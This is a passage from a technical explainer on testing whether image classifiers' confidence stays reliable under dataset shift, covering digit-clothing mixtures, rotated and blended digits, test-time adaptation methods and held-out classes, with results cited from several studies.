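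The alarm can detect a change even when the network is poorly calibrated. If a network's mean confidence is 0.99 on digits and 0.95 on clothing, the alarm will detect the clothing with a large enough window, although the network is giving very high confidence to answers that are all wrong. But if its confidences were spread the same way on clothing as on digits, no amount of clothing would set off the alarm. Something like this happened when Ackerman and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier without images of cars, and the cars they added later were never detected.

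The test can also raise an alarm when the classifier is well calibrated. If the people writing the digits became neater, confidence and accuracy could rise together, and the test would correctly detect a change. The result at a 1% share therefore shows that the neural networks' confidences were sensitive to photographs, but not whether those confidences were close to the networks' actual accuracy.

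For monitoring, the report should also include a result at a share of zero, which shows how often the alarm goes off when there are no clothing images. Repeated checks make a false alarm much more likely. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated a sample that grew from 20 values to 100 without any real change, and tested it after each addition. Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, but about 23% of the simulated samples had at least one.

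The effect was larger in a simulation from the 2021 study, which used 50 batches of 20 digits before adding any photographs. A test that compared each new batch with the first gave a false alarm in 58% of runs. One method designed for repeated testing, which adjusts its threshold as data accumulate, gave one in 0.3% of runs. A low detection level is weak evidence of a test's sensitivity if the test would probably have given an alarm without any photographs.

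### When the share changes the network

Reweighting works only if the network stays the same during the test. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* compares methods that instead update the network on the images it receives. The images of known classes came from ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise, and the images of unknown classes were similarly corrupted photographs of other objects. Images of unknown classes made up 25%, 50% or 75% of every batch.

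*Tent*, the simplest method, adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. The others try to limit the damage from unreliable images. *OSTTA* filters out images on which confidence falls after an update, *UniEnt* lowers entropy on images that seem familiar and raises it on the rest, and *SAR* skips images with high entropy or unstable updates. One version of SAR replaces the softmax with a separate score for each class, so all the scores can be low at once.

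The table gives the percentage of known-class images that each network classified correctly.

| Method | 25% unknown | 50% unknown | 75% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Tent | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| OSTTA | 40.1 | 38.3 | 35.0 |
| UniEnt | 36.7 | 35.5 | 32.4 |
| SAR | 29.6 | 26.3 | 18.4 |
| SAR with separate scores | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.9 |

The network without adaptation scores 18.2% at every share because it doesn't change. All the others classify known images less accurately as the share of unknown images grows. Each update uses the images in the current batch, and lowering the entropy on an image with no right answer trains the network to be more confident in a wrong answer. When the researchers used batches containing only unknown images, the loss on those images fell during adaptation, so the network was becoming more confident in its answers for them.

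Ordinary SAR is better than its variant at 25% and 50% clothing images but clearly worse at 75%. Unlike the crossings for fixed networks, this one happens because the networks have changed, and a reader could not predict it from the results at the two ends of the range.

Detection, the ability to separate known images from unknown ones, did not always get worse as accuracy fell. In the paper's table, UniEnt's AUROC rises from 0.472 at a 25% share to 0.536 at 75%, although the paper describes all its detection measures as worsening with the share. Both values are close to guessing, so the improvement has little practical value, but it is still a reason to report accuracy and detection separately at each share.

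The order of the images also matters. SAR classified 26.3% of the known images correctly when half of every batch was unknown, but 13.9% when whole batches of known and unknown images alternated, although the overall share of unknown images was 50% both times. Anyone reporting results for an adapting network therefore has to describe how the unknown images were spread through the test.

If a digit network adapts in this way, the experimenter has to build a real sequence of images for each share. Each sequence should start with a fresh copy of the original network, because a run at 75% clothing changes the network differently from a run at 25%.

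## Checking the result against other kinds of shift

Mixing clothing with digits tests one kind of dataset shift, and a network that handles it well can still do badly on others. Before claiming that a network's confidence is reliable under dataset shift in general, an experimenter should at least test the network on distorted digits and on unfamiliar images that look like digits.

### Digits that change but keep their labels

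A 4 tilted by 20 degrees is still a 4, so the network's answer is either right or wrong and the experimenter needs no special scoring rule. If the network gets 80% of the digits right at some angle, its mean confidence should be 0.8 for it to be calibrated. A ten-class network can produce that value, unlike the zero confidence that would be correct for clothing.

The experimenter might rotate a fixed set of 10,000 digits by 15 degrees at a time and record accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and the Brier score at each angle. Suppose accuracy falls from 99% for upright digits to 90% at 30 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees, while mean confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.94 and 0.75. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy then grows from zero to 0.04 and 0.25. Because rotation changes the images themselves, the experimenter can't calculate the result at 30 degrees from the results at 0 and 60, and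 has to run the classifier at each angle.

The original labels become unreliable when digits are rotated or blurred too much. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, and a heavily blurred digit may be unreadable. It is best to stop increasing the rotation or blur while a person can still read nearly all the digits correctly, because beyond that point the test may count reasonable predictions as errors.

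### What happened to rotated digits in 2019

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran this test on LeNet in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They rotated the MNIST test digits by increasing amounts, or slid them sideways so that pixels leaving one edge reappeared at the other. They compared an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, and *stochastic variational inference* (SVI). SVI learns a mean and a spread for every weight, then averages the predictions from random draws of the weights, here 300. They ran each method ten times.

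Every method's accuracy fell along nearly the same curve as the distortion increased, but the Brier scores differed much more. Temperature scaling, fitted on held-out ordinary digits, gave well-calibrated predictions on ordinary test digits but not on distorted ones. On the distorted digits, nearly every method except the ordinary network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling.

This failure occurs because the temperature stays fixed when the images change. Suppose that, after scaling, the network's answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time on upright digits. If rotation makes answers with the same raw scores right only 60% of the time, their confidence is still 0.9. An ensemble has some protection against this, since its members may give different answers for a tilted digit.

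SVI had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits but by far the best Brier score under large distortions. It was also the most accurate at high confidence, though this may be partly because it was the least confident method overall, so fewer of its answers would pass a high cut-off.

Ovadia and colleagues also showed the networks letters from NotMNIST, and most methods gave many of the letters high confidence. Because the letters have no correct digit, the researchers reported only entropy and confidence for them, and used accuracy and the Brier score only for the distorted digits. A report on the clothing test could sensibly separate its measures in the same way.

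### Photographs and newer networks

The methods ranked differently on photographs than on MNIST. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ensembles did best on both, and SVI was too difficult to train on ImageNet.

Across the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the median ECE was 0.127 for an ordinary network, 0.049 with temperature scaling, 0.037 for an ensemble and 0.034 with Monte Carlo dropout. The differences were larger on the harder versions. The upper quartile was 0.288 for the ordinary network, 0.180 with temperature scaling, 0.110 for the ensemble and 0.174 with dropout. Most of the ensembles' benefit came from the first five members.

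The finding that calibration gets worse as corruption increases does not hold for some newer networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image classifiers with three older ones on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet. As the corruption got stronger, ECE rose for the older classifiers, as in 2019, but fell for the recent ones. The recent classifiers were underconfident on ordinary photographs. ConvNeXt, for example, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. Corruption lowered the recent classifiers' accuracy faster than their confidence, which reduced their underconfidence.

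Recalibration removed this underconfidence. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs to 0.016. But for EVA, another recent classifier, it raised ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest strength of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest, compared with no scaling. An ensemble of digit networks that starts out underconfident could likewise have an ECE that improves as the digits tilt. Reporting the signed confidence gap at each angle would reveal this.

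Calibration on unshifted images is also a poor guide to which network will stay best calibrated under shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pretrained image models on satellite and aerial pictures. On two of the datasets, the average ECE was 0.023 for models pretrained on such pictures and 0.024 for models pretrained on everyday photographs. Under heavy simulated cloud, these figures rose to 0.44 and 0.25.

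Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles offset the damage in that study. The ensembles probably did worse than in 2019 because the researchers kept each pretrained model fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, so the members shared most of their weights. A third method, a Gaussian process, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures.

Corruption at increasing strengths is still a common test. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports ECE at each strength on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, use the same datasets and find that most calibration methods do badly under severe corruption. Their method lowered one network's ECE on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 4.11% to 0.92%, but in separate tests of CIFAR-10 classifiers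 on unfamiliar images, it raised the average AUROC only from 88.1% to 88.9%.

A single network's ECE can vary widely with the kind of shift. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the ECE of a vision transformer on several variants of ImageNet. It was 3.6% on ordinary photographs, 5.4% on artistic renditions of the same classes, 14.2% on especially difficult photographs and 15.4% on sketches. It rose to 26.2% on images altered by a program the researchers had trained to change an image's appearance as much as possible while keeping a group of classifiers in agreement. This encourages confident mistakes, so 26.2% is closer to a worst case than to an everyday one.

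Artificial distortions also can't replace natural changes, such as the new hospitals and scanners in Roschewitz and colleagues' tests. For a digit network, the closest equivalent is a set of digits from different writers or a different scanner.

### Blending each digit with a garment

Another test blends a digit and a garment pixel by pixel:

blended pixel = (1 − r) × digit pixel + r × clothing pixel

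Here r is the blending ratio, and raising it changes every image. At r = 0.3, each image is a digit with a faint garment over it. A mixed test set with a 30% share of clothing instead has 70 unaltered digits and 30 unaltered garments in every 100 images.

Park, Jo and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance of Self-Supervised Learning*, blended CIFAR-10 photographs with images from other collections, making 10,000 blends at each ratio. They counted the classifier as correct when it gave the label of the CIFAR-10 photograph. Its accuracy fell as the ratio rose, sooner with some collections than with others. Accuracy hardly changed up to a ratio of 0.3 with house numbers from SVHN, but began to fall at 0.1 with scene photographs from LSUN.

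A sweep curve can't show that difference, because accuracy at a given share is the same for house numbers as for scenes.

Park and colleagues used the blending ratio as a measure of distance from the training data, although they call that assumption debatable. The blends mostly became easier to detect as the ratio rose. In a similar test on text, they replaced sentences in English documents with Vietnamese ones. For a model without pretraining, detection improved until about two-thirds of the text was Vietnamese, then got worse, but was high again when all the text was Vietnamese. A higher ratio therefore doesn't always make an input easier to distinguish from the training data.

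Blending can also be part of training. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (MixOE), Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) blend familiar images with unrelated ones and train the network to lower its confidence in proportion. For a network with K classes, the target confidence is

(1 − r) + r / K

With ten classes this is 1 − 0.9r, so a half-and-half blend has a target of 0.55. In the sweep, an ideal network has a confidence of 1 on every digit and 0.1 on every garment, so its mean confidence at a garment share of π is 1 − 0.9π. This is also 0.55 at a 50% share, but each image in the set has a confidence of either 1 or 0.1. Mean confidence in the sweep changes linearly with π for any fixed network, whereas confidence on blends changes linearly with r only if the network has learned to behave that way.

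The MixOE target doesn't guarantee calibration either. If a network still classified 95% of half-blended digits correctly but gave each a confidence of 0.55, it would be underconfident by 0.40. An experimenter should therefore plot accuracy and confidence together for the blends, and count the digit as the correct answer as long as people can still read it.

Blending in a clothing image also makes the digit fainter, which could lower confidence even if the garment itself has no effect. Where a white pen stroke on a black background overlaps an evenly grey garment, a clothing share of r reduces the difference in brightness between stroke and background from 1 to 1 − r. Blending the same digits with a plain black image reduces the contrast by the same amount, so it serves as a control. If confidence falls just as far with the black image, the garment isn't responsible.

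### Unfamiliar images that resemble digits

Clothing is easy to tell from digits, so a harder test uses images that look more like digits. Handwritten letters are an obvious choice, and Hein and colleagues found that their ordinary LeNet was more confident on letters than on clothing. The experimenter should report letters such as O separately, because no classifier can be expected to reject a letter that looks just like a digit.

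Leaving one digit out of training makes it possible to test the network on an unfamiliar class without changing the source of the images. The experimenter trains a network on nine digits and tests it on the tenth, whose images come from the same writers and went through the same scanning and preprocessing. The network has nine outputs, so its lowest possible confidence is 1/9, or about 0.11. Some digits are likely to be harder to reject than others, because a 4 can look like a 9 while a 0 resembles few other digits. It is therefore best to leave out each digit in turn, which takes 100 networks at ten seeds per digit. Because these are new networks, the results describe the training method rather than the network used in the clothing test.

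Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with photographs. They trained networks on some bird species and tested them on other bird species, butterflies, cars and aircraft. The table shows the percentage of these unfamiliar images that fell below a confidence cut-off that 95% of familiar images passed, averaged over three choices of which species to leave out. *Outlier exposure* also trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly on unrelated photographs, which here included no birds, butterflies, cars or aircraft.

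| Training method | Butterflies, cars and aircraft rejected | New bird species rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.0% | 21.4% |
| MixOE with pixel blending | 86.3% | 26.7% |

Outlier exposure nearly solved the easy test but did not improve results on the hard one. MixOE improved results on both, but the network still accepted almost three-quarters of the images of new species. Likewise, a digit network trained on noise could become much less confident on clothing but stay just as confident on a digit left out of its training, and the clothing test would show only the improvement.

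Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct. The classifiers got only about 80% of the familiar sequences right, so unfamiliar bacteria were probably not the only cause of these errors.

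### Whether the pair is too easy

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz object to this kind of test. They cite pairing MNIST with Fashion-MNIST as an example of "simplistic benchmarking" from which "little is learned about uncertainty estimation for the real world". They make the same complaint about artificial noise and blur, so adding distorted digits wouldn't answer their objection.

ImageNot is an alternative test that takes both the familiar and the unfamiliar classes from ImageNet. A trained network was used to measure how similar the 1,000 classes look, the classes were arranged in a tree by similarity, and 266 were taken from each side of its first split. Because all the images come from one collection, the classifier can't spot the unfamiliar classes by differences between collections, such as image size or style. But the first split separates the two most dissimilar groups, so ImageNot is probably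 still easier than telling new bird species from known ones.

Mukhoti and colleagues add that researchers choose dataset pairs such as digits and clothing rather arbitrarily, with no guarantee that the results apply elsewhere, and that scores on them are already close to perfect. To make a harder test, they trained a model to generate images that look like MNIST digits but on which a group of classifiers disagree. Using confidence as the score, four networks separated clothing from digits with AUROCs between 98.8% and 99.2%, but their AUROCs fell to between 64.1% and 72.8% on the generated near-digits.

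Some of the near-digits may be legible digits, so high confidence on them would be right. The researchers did check that generated images no longer belonged to a known class, but they did so on CIFAR-10. Even so, a drop of about 30 points is a strong warning against relying on the clothing test to support a method like Schut and colleagues'. The partly edited digits in that method are probably much closer to near-digits than to clothing.

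The objection holds for detection scores, which barely distinguish one network from another. It is weaker for mean confidence, which has ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 on clothing images across ordinary LeNets. A network that averages 0.85 on these images has a serious fault, and the test finds it in minutes. Because the experimenter knows exactly which images have no correct answer, a bad result is informative, though a good one is little evidence of how the network will handle harder images.

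Mukhoti and colleagues found that, among networks trained on the same data, those that did better on harder sets of unfamiliar images broadly did better on the usual sets too. Ovadia and colleagues compared training datasets instead, and found that methods ranked differently on MNIST than on the others. The clothing test may therefore give a rough ranking of digit networks, but it is a poor way to choose a method for photographs.

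For a digit network, the most useful additional tests are rotating the images and leaving one digit out of training. Rotation shows whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy. Leaving out a digit shows how the network handles a new class that resembles the known ones. The table lists these and the other tests, with the conclusion each can support.

| Test | What changes | Do correct labels exist? | What a good result supports |
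|---|---|---|---|
| Digits mixed with clothing | The share of clothing in the test set | For the digits only | The network has low confidence on images very unlike digits |
| Rotated, shifted or blurred digits | The appearance of every digit | Yes, while people can read them | Confidence keeps pace with accuracy under that distortion |
| Digits from new writers or scanners | The source of the digits | Yes | Calibration carries over to that source |
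| Digits blended with clothing | The content of every image | The digit's label, while people can read it | Confidence keeps pace with accuracy as the digit fades |
| Digits mixed with letters | The kind of unfamiliar image | For the digits only, though some letters pass for digits | The network has low confidence on other handwriting |
| One digit left out of training | The classes the network learns | Not for the missing digit | The training method gives low confidence on a new class from the same source |
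| Generated near-digits | How closely unfamiliar images resemble digits | Not if the images are truly unreadable | The network has low confidence on shapes that only resemble digits |
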